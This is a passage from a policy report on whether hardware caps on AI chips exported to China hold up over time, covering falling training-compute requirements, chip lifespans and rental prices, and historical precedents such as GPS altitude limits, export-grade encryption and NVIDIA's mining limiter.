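| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates | Weighted average | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 1.5- to 7.5-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher's method measures catch-up, or how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. The regressions come closer to measuring how much improved methods help the leading developers. Catch-up is likely to be faster, because followers know that the goal is possible and can learn from the model that got there first. The studies also cover different years and stages of training. The 2024 regression and Gundlach's experiments end before reasoning models appeared and cover only the main training run. Scher's data include refinements made after that run, which raise scores a great deal but add little to the recorded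 compute.

Benchmark scores may also overstate progress, since developers train for well-known tests and some test questions leak into training data. Data is scarce for every method because leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they used.

These choices carry over into policy documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute needed falls roughly two- to sixfold a year, based on a single 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts the fall at 3- to 60-fold. The first range implies that requirements halve every 5 to 12 months, and the second every 2 to 8 months. The lower range fits the evidence on the main training run, but it probably understates how fast the total compute needed to copy a recent model is falling.

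### Distillation, data and thinking time

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation. That figure excludes the computation used to train the original, so distillation can look like a huge gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues tried to remove distilled models from their 2025 estimate, though developers often don't reveal which models are distilled. Scher kept them in, reasoning that followers will use whatever models already exist. Scher's choice seems better for a company with capped chips, as long as the company can get access to a stronger model. But distillation can't produce a capability that no existing model has.

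Most of these studies also count better training data as "algorithmic" progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, discusses nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. The essay's rough breakdown is sixfold from cheaper hardware, eightfold from better data, fivefold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the chips. Excluding hardware, the reduction is a hundredfold, so the cost halved every 13 months or slightly less. The breakdown is a guess by someone who disclaims expertise, but the two training costs are actual figures, and they suggest a much slower rate for models of that size than Scher's figures do for recent ones.

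Finally, a developer can use less training compute by letting the model compute for longer when it answers. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models did as well on some benchmarks as ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute. Estimates based on training alone count this entirely as a reduction in compute, although part of the cost has moved to the user. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B cost more to run through the tests than the larger model it beat, because it wrote much longer answers. Scher considers running costs unimportant for the worst dangers, and cites a study in which AI models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A critic of the analysis replied that running costs do matter for harder tasks. Moving compute from training to answering benefits owners of H20s, which generate text about as fast as H800s.

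Running a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling prices of models with public weights to estimate that the cost drops about threefold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Part of this drop probably comes from distillation too, since each new generation of large models makes better small ones possible.

### Access and performance

When training needs less computation, more people can reach a given capability, and those with the most computation can also do more. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because both hardware and methods improved. By 2021, anyone still willing to spend $1,000 could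 train a much better classifier. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover each new capability first, and others reach it later.

The two effects bear on the two purposes of a cap, denial and distance. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train, that a buyer with capped chips can manage 10^25, and that the leading developer can manage 10^27. The buyer needs a tenfold gain in efficiency, which takes about 3.3 halvings:

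```
delay  =  h × log2(shortfall)  =  h × log2(10)  =  3.3 × h
```

A buyer limited to a tenth of the computation that a capability now requires could reach it in about three years at Gundlach and colleagues' rate, 28 months at the 8.4-month halving time, a year at Epoch AI's best guess, and about seven months if the requirement fell sixtyfold a year. Lowering the cap by another factor of ten would add the same delay again. A fixed cap that still allows substantial training can therefore postpone the capability but not prevent it permanently.

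If an export threshold is meant to keep the buyer behind, efficiency gains that both sides share cancel out, and the gap can even widen. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and have become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. DeepSeek, by contrast, publishes many of its methods, so its American competitors can use them too.

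However, a constant ratio of computation doesn't guarantee a constant advantage. Some tasks have a maximum performance, so followers catch up once the leader has little room to improve. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a hundred times more computation would now improve accuracy very little. But in direct contests such as financial trading, a tiny advantage may be worth a great deal. Followers can also skip the training if a leader publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them.

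### When everyone can reach the dangerous level

A relative lead helps much less against a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability. According to *The Closing Window*, as training needs less compute, regulators could first have to lower the threshold at which they start monitoring it, and developers could then do dangerous training on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics card were enough for such training, controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

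Pilz and colleagues reply that the leader can use its advantage for defence. A company with a stronger model can find and fix software flaws before weaker models find them. This is more convincing for computer security than for biology, as they concede, because even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped to design. Specialised models may also need little computation from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, which a single H20 running at its peak 16-bit rate could perform in eight days. AlphaFold is not a weapon, but no cap in the American rules would have stopped anyone from obtaining a tool that takes so little computation to train.

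How soon general-purpose models can be trained with that little compute is much less certain. The 2024 regression offers no good evidence that tiny models can match large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the smallest training runs had gained least from new methods. However, distillation could help small models catch up by letting them learn from large ones. Pilz and colleagues advise governments to prepare defences between a capability's first appearance and its spread, and to restrict capabilities early if no defence is likely to work against them. A cap can lengthen that interval, but how much depends on how quickly compute requirements halve, which is uncertain by at least a factor of five.

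## How long AI chips stay in use, and how far a limit drifts

Software gains accumulate for as long as a capped chip runs, so the longer the chip lasts, the weaker its cap becomes. Estimates of a chip's life range from two years to more than eight, partly because people measure different things. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its accounting life is the period over which the owner spreads its cost in financial accounts. Its economic life ends when running it costs more than it earns, or when the owner can make more money by using its space and electricity for a newer chip. Service life, the time until the owner stops using the chip for AI work, normally follows economic life unless the chip breaks first.

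### How often chips break

Some of the clearest data on chip replacements come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 of its A100s over 895 days and 608 of its H100s over 146 days. During those periods, the operators replaced four A100s that would no longer start and two H100s with memory faults.

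```
A100:  4 ÷ (448 × 895 ÷ 365)  =  0.36% a year
H100:  2 ÷ (608 × 146 ÷ 365)  =  0.82% a year
```

If those rates stayed constant, about 98% of the A100s and 95% of the H100s would survive six years. But six replacements are a small sample, and the data cannot show whether failures become more common after the third year. Delta's chips were also used fairly lightly, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

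Harder use doesn't seem to have destroyed older chips. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100, at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4% had a double-bit memory error, a serious fault that the chip can't correct itself. The total failure rate must have been higher, because this figure covers only one kind of fault.

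A much higher figure, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times and faults in their memory another 72 times, or about nine interruptions a year per hundred chips. SpaceDaily reported this as an annual failure rate, but Zeoli objects that Meta counted interruptions, not replacements. The Delta data support the objection. Cui and colleagues recorded 14,821 critical errors on the A100s, but the operators replaced only four chips. Restarting the chip clears many errors, and a chip with a bad row of memory can switch to a spare row.

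Newer chips may be less reliable at first. *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous set of research notes, cites the analyst Dylan Patel's figure that 15% of Blackwell chips have to go back to the maker. It describes these as early failures that testing can catch, so they are weak evidence of how long the remaining chips will last.

### What companies put in their accounts

Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost of their AI hardware over roughly five or six years. These periods have grown. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) reports that Amazon went from three years to four for its servers in January 2020. By 2024 it had reached six. Microsoft and Alphabet went from four years to six.

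In January 2025 Amazon shortened the useful life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five. It cited the pace of development in AI and machine learning in its filing, which Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* reproduces. That same month, Meta lengthened the useful life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to filings cited by Hudson Labs. Meta has since extended some non-AI servers to seven years, according to Calcalist.

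A longer depreciation period makes a company look more profitable without changing anything in the data centre. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year in the accounts over four years and $5,000 a year over eight. The investor Michael Burry thinks the largest technology companies use periods that are too long, and estimates that they will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

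Accounting lives are weak evidence of how long chips stay in use. They are management's forecasts, they usually cover ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and a company can keep using a chip after its book value reaches zero. But Amazon's change shows that one large owner expected some of its equipment to go out of date sooner than it had previously expected.

### What an old chip can still earn

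Rents are better evidence because somebody is paying them. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 when it launched the service in 2020. By September 2026 the rent was between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year by Zeoli's calculation. Running the chip costs about $0.40 an hour, nearly all of it for data-centre space, so the owner of a six-year-old A100 still does better by renting it out than by switching it off. If rents kept falling at the same rate, even A100s at the low end of that range would cover their running costs until about 2031. In August the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs to 2029.

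The H100's rent has moved less smoothly. It was more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. One-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 by October 2025, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026. In October 2026, an index of transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 정 (2026) attributes a 22% rise in a single month to a shortage of newer chips. The high rents of 2026 therefore partly reflect scarcity and could fall quickly if supply caught up.

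At least two of the capped A800s were also still for rent three years after BIS removed the test that prompted their cap. On 14 November 2026, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed them at about $0.47 an hour on Vast.ai, an online marketplace. The cheapest comparable A100 cost $0.53, but that price had doubled within a week, so the difference is weak evidence of how much the cap reduces a chip's value. At $0.47, the A800's owner would barely cover the running cost that Zeoli estimates.

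A chip can also be replaced while it is still profitable. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), points out that many data centres can't get more electricity. Their owners have to compare what old and new chips earn per kilowatt, and at some point a new chip could make better use of the old one's power.

In September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a B200, from the Blackwell generation, for $6.75. The H100 draws up to about 700 watts and the B200 up to about 1,000, so the H100 earned roughly $4.69 per kilowatt each hour and the B200 $6.75. That 44% gain is a good reason to put B200s in a new building, but a weaker reason to replace H100s that the owner has already paid for, because the new chips also have to earn back their purchase price.

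### Two or three years, or six and more

Burry and Mihir Kshirsagar, a researcher at the Princeton centre, put the realistic life of an AI chip at two or three years. The main source on physical wear is an unnamed Google architect. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* reports the architect's view that a chip at 60% to 70% utilisation survives one or two years, and three at most. Nobody has published data to support this, and the Oak Ridge record contradicts it. Obsolescence is a stronger argument for a short life. The same article states that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips run trained models four to five times as fast as the H100, so a company still using H100s may be unable to match its competitors' prices.

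On the other side, NVIDIA defended a chip life of four to six years in November 2025. Alphabet's head of infrastructure said the company's own AI chips, TPUs, were still in full use at seven and eight years old. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke, a software engineer who reviewed the evidence. All three companies benefit if investors expect chips to last.

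The dates when cloud companies withdraw old chips are easier to verify. Zeoli gives service lives of about seven years for the K80, eight for the V100 on Microsoft's cloud, and nine for the P100, whose last machines Google shut down in September 2026. But these figures count the years until the last chips were withdrawn. A cloud company may have removed most of its P100s years earlier, and the remaining customers may not have been using them for AI.

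Much of the disagreement over how long AI chips stay in use comes from differences in what the chips are used for. Epoch AI measured how long each chip design was used for frontier training, which it defined as training models that were among the ten largest by computation when published. For the five designs from the V100 onwards that were no longer used this way, the median time from the chip's release to the last such model was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Developers kept training smaller notable models on chips for up to 6.5 years after release. A chip installed in a data centre a year after its release has one year less of use in frontier training.

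The relevant period is about four years if a rule is meant to keep a rival behind the leading developers. If the rule is meant to deny a fixed capability, the period lasts as long as anyone can still run the chip. For A100s and H100s, six years or more now looks more likely than three.

### Old chips in China

Nobody appears to have published how many A800s, H800s or H20s Chinese companies have retired, or at what age. The newsletter ChinaTalk assumed a three-year chip life when it compared the cost of AI computing in China and America in February 2026. According to *GPU Useful Life*, ChinaTalk added in a footnote that chips may last much longer, and that three years may simply be when upgrading becomes cheaper.

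That reason for upgrading applies less in a country where the newer chip is illegal or scarce. A Chinese owner who switches off an H800 cannot count on getting a Blackwell chip to replace it, and needs an American licence even to get another H800. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The apparent smuggling and the tripling of Chinese prices for H200 servers make it likely that old chips stay in use longer in China than in America.

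But the largest Chinese companies are still adding capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's site at Zhangbei grew from the equivalent of 66,000 H100s to 130,000 around the start of 2026. A company like this might move its capped chips from training to answering users' questions, or sell them, without outsiders noticing.

### An illustration: a capped chip installed in mid-2023

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that a Chinese company installed an H800 on 1 July 2023 and retires it after three, six or eight years. The calculation below uses the actual dates of threshold changes up to November 2026 and assumes that later changes come at the same average interval of just under ten months. For software, it uses halving times of 8, 12 and 24 months. Eight months is close to the best-known regression estimate and to the threefold yearly fall in development cost that Epoch AI gives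 in its review of 2025. Twenty-four months is slower than any of the central estimates.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has increased fivefold a year since 2020. The last column assumes that the leading training runs keep growing at that rate.

| Retired after | Threshold changes | Fall, halving every 8 months | Fall, every 12 months | Fall, every 24 months | Growth of leading training runs |
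|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (mid-2026) | 4 | 23 times | 8 times | 2.8 times | 125 times |
| 6 years (mid-2029) | 8 | 512 times | 64 times | 8 times | 15,625 times |
| 8 years (mid-2031) | 10 | 4,096 times | 256 times | 16 times | 390,625 times |

The rule changes in the first row have already happened. The count includes the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. Without it, the average interval between changes is longer, and the numbers of changes are three, six and eight.

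DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months. After six years of progress at the eight-month rate, four H800s could train an equally capable model in the same time. At the 12-month rate it would take 32, and at the 24-month rate 256. The four-chip estimate is the least believable. Four H800s have only 320 gigabytes of memory in total, so the equally capable model would have to be far smaller than V3, and experiments suggest that small training runs benefit least from new methods.

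The fastest published rates give absurd results over such a period. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability fell tenfold every year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, it would fall a millionfold in six years. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak rate could then reproduce V3 in a little over two hours. Rates measured over a year or two of catching up probably can't continue for a chip's whole life.

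The leading developers' training runs grow faster than requirements fall. Over six years, the share of a leading run that a fixed number of capped chips could supply would shrink by a factor of 15,625. To keep the same share with H800s, a company that began with 2,048 would need 32 million. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is four- to sixfold a year, which puts the six-year factor between about 4,100 and 46,700.

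Growth in frontier training runs may well slow down. Their computing power has been rising fivefold a year, while the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been rising 2.5-fold a year. Training runs have outpaced chip sales because the leading companies have been taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI expects the growth of training runs to depend more directly on total production once that share is large enough. If training runs grew 2.5-fold a year, the capped chip's share would fall by a factor of 244 over six years instead of 15,625, which would still leave the chip far behind.

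### What the answer depends on

How long a chip stays in use has little effect on whether its cap still matches the law. The H800 in the illustration lost its legal advantage with the October 2023 rule, less than four months after it was installed. Even if Burry is right and the chip lasts only two years, it would still be in use after the rule it was built for had changed. Fewer revisions would not have helped, since that one was enough to make the cap outdated.

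If the aim is denial, the halving time matters most. Doubling the service life has exactly the same effect as halving the halving time. But the data on chips narrow the life to perhaps four to eight years, while published halving times run from two months to nearly a year. For the cap to hold until retirement, the halving time must be at least:

```
minimum halving time  =  service life ÷ log2(initial shortfall)
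```

The shortfall is how many times more computation the dangerous capability needs than the buyer can supply when the chips are installed.

| Initial shortfall | 3-year life | 6-year life | 8-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 100 times | 5.4 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| 1,000 times | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 9.6 months |

With a tenfold shortfall, the cap would not last six years under any central estimate of the halving time. With a 100-fold shortfall, it would barely last six years, and only under the slowest estimate, about 11 months. With a 1,000-fold shortfall, it would last six years at the best-known estimate of 8.4 months, but not eight years. This assumes the buyer adds no chips, since each doubling of their number shortens the delay by one halving time.

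The cap itself supplies only part of the shortfall. An H20 has 6.7 times less computing power than an uncapped H100, which is worth 2.7 halvings:

| Halving time | Delay from the H20's cap alone |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 22 months |
| 12 months | 33 months |
| 24 months | 66 months |

Only the last of these comes close to a six-year life. The H800's cap is weaker, as its links are 2.25 times slower than the H100's. Even if training speed depended entirely on link speed, the delay would be about nine months at the eight-month rate. DeepSeek's experience suggests that a skilled developer would lose much less time.

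If the aim is to keep the buyer behind the leaders, software gains that both sides share don't affect the gap, which depends on how fast each side adds computing power. A limit would still serve this aim when the chips are retired, under any of the growth rates above, provided that the buyer's total capacity grows more slowly than the leaders'.

That condition has much more to do with new purchases than with old chips. When Alibaba's Zhangbei site reached the equivalent of 130,000 H100s in January 2026, the largest known data centre had about 470,000, less than four times as many. By November the largest had 1.5 million. The limits on Alibaba's older chips would make almost no difference to the gap if it could buy enough uncapped H200s to keep pace. If it could buy nothing new, it would fall behind at nearly the same speed with or without caps on its old chips.

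## Older products with fixed numeric limits

The first AI chips with export caps are only four years old, so nobody has yet observed such a cap over a chip's whole life. Numeric limits have a longer history in satellite-navigation receivers, encryption software, mobile phones and graphics cards. In most of these cases, the reason for the number changed while people were still using the products.

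### GPS receivers

A GPS receiver calculates its position and speed from satellite signals. The same calculation could guide a ballistic missile, which flies much faster and higher than an airliner, so many receivers stop giving results above about 1,000 knots (1,850 km/h) or 18,000 metres. Engineers call these cut-offs "CoCom limits", after the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western governments agreed to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc. The committee dissolved in March 1994, but similar limits continued under American law and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an agreement among governments to restrict missile exports.

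Deltek's *US Munitions List Category XV* reproduces the older American wording, which covered receivers designed to give results above 60,000 feet (18,288 metres) "and at 1,000 knots velocity or greater". A receiver that worked beyond only one of these limits was therefore not covered. But some makers' receivers stop at either limit, while others stop only when they pass both, according to Wikipedia's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*. Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits* explains that the Trimble Copernicus stops at either limit and keeps resetting until it is back within both.

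| User | Typical height and speed | Stops only beyond both limits | Stops beyond either limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 12,000 m, 500 knots | Works | Works |
| Scientific balloon | Up to 38,000 m, drifting with the wind | Works | Fails |
| Small satellite | 500,000 m, about 15,000 knots | Fails | Fails |

The height for balloons comes from McGaw (2013), in *GPS at 60,000 feet*, an email discussion among hobbyists. A balloon with the stricter kind of receiver loses its position for the highest part of its flight, although the munitions list never required this. Makers probably had little reason to be precise, since few customers fly that high and an overly strict limit carries no legal risk. Another hobbyist in the discussion said receivers from the Swiss company u-blox have an altitude limit of 50,000 metres, higher than nearly all balloons fly.

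Satellite builders need a receiver without altitude or speed cut-offs. Makers usually set these cut-offs in firmware, so they can sell the same hardware with or without them. *Export laws don't just affect crypto* (Green, 1996) quotes a specification sheet for a receiver limited to 60,000 feet and 1,000 knots. The sheet listed options for higher altitudes and speeds of up to 25,000 knots, but only in the United States. A university elsewhere that wanted to put the receiver in orbit would have needed export approval or another supplier.

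The State Department (2016) later rewrote part of the munitions list to describe more precisely what it still controlled. The Office of Space Commerce's *ITAR Controls on GPS/GNSS Receivers Updated* (2016) notes that the vast majority of civil receivers fall outside the new criteria and come under the Commerce Department's rules instead. BIS later found that it had failed to take over the controls on some receivers that the State Department had released. It corrected the error in December 2018 and expected only 12 licence applications a year as a result, according to Visual Compliance's *Control of Military Electronic Equipment and Other Items* (2018).

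The MTCR's *Technical Annex* (2024) still lists satellite-navigation receivers as controlled items. For receivers designed for aircraft, it now sets a speed threshold of 600 metres per second, or nearly 1,170 knots, and no longer includes an altitude threshold. The concern about missiles has therefore outlasted both CoCom and the original numbers. An old receiver that shuts down at 18,000 metres is in much the same position as the A800, because its cap applies to a quantity that the rule no longer uses. This matters little, however, because a balloonist can buy a better receiver cheaply.

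### Export-grade encryption

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles how many an attacker has to try. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers agree on a secret over an open line, needs much longer keys because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts, such as splitting a large number into its prime factors. For most of the 1990s, American rules generally limited exported software to 40 bits for ordinary keys and 512 bits for public keys.

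The government relaxed these limits in stages. In December 1996 it allowed 56-bit exports by companies that committed to building systems that let others recover encrypted data (Federal Register, 1996). Two years later the Commerce Department allowed exports with keys of any length to several kinds of customer, including insurers and online merchants. The Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS, then extended this to private buyers in all but a few embargoed countries in *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000).

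The 2000 rule also made it easy to upgrade existing products. If a company changed only the key length of a product the government had already classified, it could export the stronger version after certifying the change in a letter. *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) gives the example of moving from a 56-bit key to a 168-bit one.

According to the same guidance, strong encryption was still controlled even if it shipped "dormant", meaning that the maker had to activate it before use. The present chip formulas, by contrast, do not count processing blocks that the maker has permanently switched off.

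The government had allowed companies to strengthen their products but did not require them to remove the weak versions. Web servers had originally needed weak encryption so that customers abroad, whose browsers had only export-grade encryption, could connect. Many servers still accepted the weak keys long after those browsers had disappeared.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on an encryption method. Modern browsers no longer asked for export-grade keys, but an attacker between the browser and the server could ask for one on the browser's behalf, and a bug made many browsers accept it. To break the key, the attacker had to factor a 512-bit number, which researchers had first done in 1999 and which took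 a few hours on rented computers by 2015. Many servers used the same weak key for days, so an attacker could break it once and then impersonate the website until the key changed.

More than a quarter of secure web servers still supported these keys 15 years after the rule changed. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) reported that the websites of the National Security Agency (NSA), the White House and the tax authority did too. The rule was meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but it also left these American government sites open to attack.

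Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet every day after the announcement and measured how many servers accepted the weak keys:

| Servers | 3 March 2015 | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| At the million most popular domain names | 9.6% | 8.5% |

A handful of companies probably caused the steep fall in the first row. Cryptography Engineering noted that most of the affected sites seemed to belong to content distribution networks, which deliver web pages on behalf of many customers. One such company can fix thousands of sites with a single change. The share barely moved among the most popular domain names, where many separate operators had to act. After a week of publicity, the sites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still on the list.

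A second attack, Logjam, followed in May and used a flaw in the protocol itself. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that 8.4% of secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. These sites used a different kind of public-key encryption based on a large prime number, and 82% of them used the same prime because the Apache web server software included it. After a week of preparatory calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

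This case also shows how the effect of a fixed limit can change as software improves. In 2015, the last stage of the preparatory calculation took 60,000 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core). By 2017, better software needed only 9,000 on the same hardware. According to Adrian and colleagues, the original key sizes were meant to be breakable only by the NSA, but the sizes stayed the same while the computation needed to break them fell for everyone.

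Both groups demonstrated the attacks themselves and reported no thefts by criminals, so the actual damage is unknown. A capped AI chip would not create the same danger, because slow links don't expose their owner to eavesdropping. The comparison is more useful for showing how long a limit can last. Any server operator could have turned off export-grade encryption at any time after 2000, but hundreds of thousands did not. In 2016, David Adrian, one of the Logjam researchers, estimated that about 1% of servers still supported the mode that Logjam exploited, according to Threatpost.

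### A hidden limit in mobile phones

GEA-1 is a cipher that protected mobile internet connections on second-generation phone networks. The European standards body ETSI designed it in 1998 with a 64-bit key and required that it be "generally exportable" under the restrictions of the time. ETSI kept the algorithm secret and published no limit on its strength.

Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the design of GEA-1 from an anonymous source. Their paper, *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021), showed that the cipher offered only 40 bits of security. GEA-1 fills three internal registers from the key. Two of them together hold 64 bits, which should allow about 2^64 starting states, but the way GEA-1 fills them allows only 2^40, about 17 million times fewer. The researchers tried a million random variations of the design, and none came close to being as weak,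 so they concluded that the weakness was deliberate. ETSI told the news site Motherboard in 2021 that export rules had limited the cipher's strength.

The export controls behind GEA-1's limit were eased after about a year, which allowed ETSI to produce a stronger successor, GEA-2. In 2013, ETSI prohibited GEA-1 in new phones. Yet when Beierle and colleagues tested phones released between 2016 and 2018, including models from Apple, Samsung and Huawei, all of them still supported GEA-1.

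Few people were using GEA-1 by then. In a survey of 100 network operators, none had chosen it as their preferred cipher. But as with FREAK, a device that merely supports the weak option is at risk, even if it normally uses a stronger one. An attacker who has recorded a conversation protected by a stronger cipher can later trick the phone into using GEA-1 with the same key, recover that key and read the recording.

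ETSI's ban had little effect on these phones because nobody checked for compliance. The researchers warned the industry before they published, which gave manufacturers time to remove the cipher with software updates, according to CASA's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists*. From January 2021, more than 20 years after the export rules had eased, the industry's certification scheme included tests that new phones do not support GEA-1. Phone makers and users could not have known in 1999 that the cipher needed removing, because its limit was secret.

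### Mining limits on graphics cards

The cases so far involve different products, so it is hard to separate the effect of a limit's permanence from the effects of other differences. NVIDIA's response to cryptocurrency mining allows a closer comparison because in 2021 the company sold two kinds of limited product for the same reason, and that reason disappeared for both on the same day.

Owners of graphics cards could earn Ethereum, a digital currency, by mining, which meant having the cards repeat a particular calculation. By early 2021 miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. That February NVIDIA launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognised Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half, while games ran at full speed. The driver, the card's firmware and the chip jointly enforced the limit. In May NVIDIA extended the limiter to newly made versions of several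 other models. Cards already sold kept their full mining speed.

NVIDIA introduced a separate line of cards for miners, called CMP ("cryptocurrency mining processor"). These cards had no display outputs. The fastest, the CMP 170HX, used the same die design as the A100, from which NVIDIA later made the A800. It had only 8 gigabytes of memory and a very slow connection to the host computer. Independent tests found that the most common form of 32-bit arithmetic ran at about a thirtieth of the expected speed. This hardly affected miners because Ethereum mining depends mainly on memory bandwidth. NVIDIA later limited the H20 similarly, reducing its arithmetic speed but keeping its memory fast.

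On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that does not use mining. About a month later, users found that NVIDIA's latest driver no longer applied the limiter, so a free update could restore a limited gaming card's full mining speed. NVIDIA released no such update for the CMP cards, whose arithmetic stayed slow. The kind of mining they were built for had largely disappeared, and they were poorly suited to most other work.

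| | Gaming cards with the limiter | CMP 170HX |
|---|---|---|
| What NVIDIA limited | Ethereum mining | General arithmetic, memory size and host connection |
| How it enforced the limit | Driver, firmware and chip | Not fully disclosed |
| After Ethereum mining ended | Limit gone within about a month | No change |
| Weakness | Users had weakened it before it ended | Resale value depended on mining |

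The updatable limit was less secure. Users had weakened it well before Ethereum changed, so it was only partly effective for part of its life. That weakness would matter more to a regulator trying to keep computing power from a determined government than to a company trying to deter miners.

Other factors complicate this comparison. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to leave the CMP cards slow, since a fully working CMP 170HX could have competed with the much more expensive A100. It is also unclear how much of the reduction was physically permanent and how much NVIDIA could have reversed with firmware. Even at full arithmetic speed, a card without a display output would have been of little use to a gamer. The case most clearly shows that the company controlling an updatable limit can remove it almost as soon as it no longer serves its purpose, if the company wants to.

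NVIDIA had little reason to keep the limiter. Gamers disliked it, it no longer affected any significant demand, and removing it took only a routine driver release. With an export cap, the maker would need the government's agreement to raise the limit, and the government may have reasons to delay.

### Computers without a cap

In the 1990s the United States also set numerical thresholds for exports of fast computers. It measured them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), an earlier attempt at what TPP does now. From 1996 the rules divided countries into four groups, with separate limits for each. The third group included China, Russia, India and Israel, and for civilian buyers there the government raised the limit five times in less than three years:

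| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in the third group (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. Ordinary computers improved so fast that the old limits soon covered products anyone could buy. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop computer was fast enough to fall under some of the restrictions, and Apple advertised it with pictures of tanks. In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, a measure better suited to modern processors.

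The computers had no permanent performance cap. When the government raised the limit, exporters could sell faster machines immediately, and customers with older ones had lost no performance to a cap. If makers had capped their machines at 7,000 MTOPS in 1996, a customer still using one in 2002 would have had less than 4% of the performance the rules then allowed.

The drawback was that the government had less control over a machine once it had left the country. A buyer could add processors or connect several machines that were each under the limit. From late 1997 Congress required officials to visit the fastest computers sold to the third group once they had been delivered. A visit could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but not how its owner would use it later. A hardware cap would have limited each machine without any visits, though it wouldn't have stopped a buyer from connecting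 several.

Caps were also easier to do without because the government only raised these limits between 1996 and 2002, so a computer that had been legal to sell remained legal. The AI chip thresholds, by contrast, have moved both up and down.

### What decided how long a limit lasted

| Product | Limit | Where it was | When the reason changed | What happened to products in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
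| GPS receivers | 1,000 knots, 18,000 m | Firmware | Regulators later dropped the altitude test, but the concern about missiles remains | Kept their cut-offs unless the maker changed the firmware |
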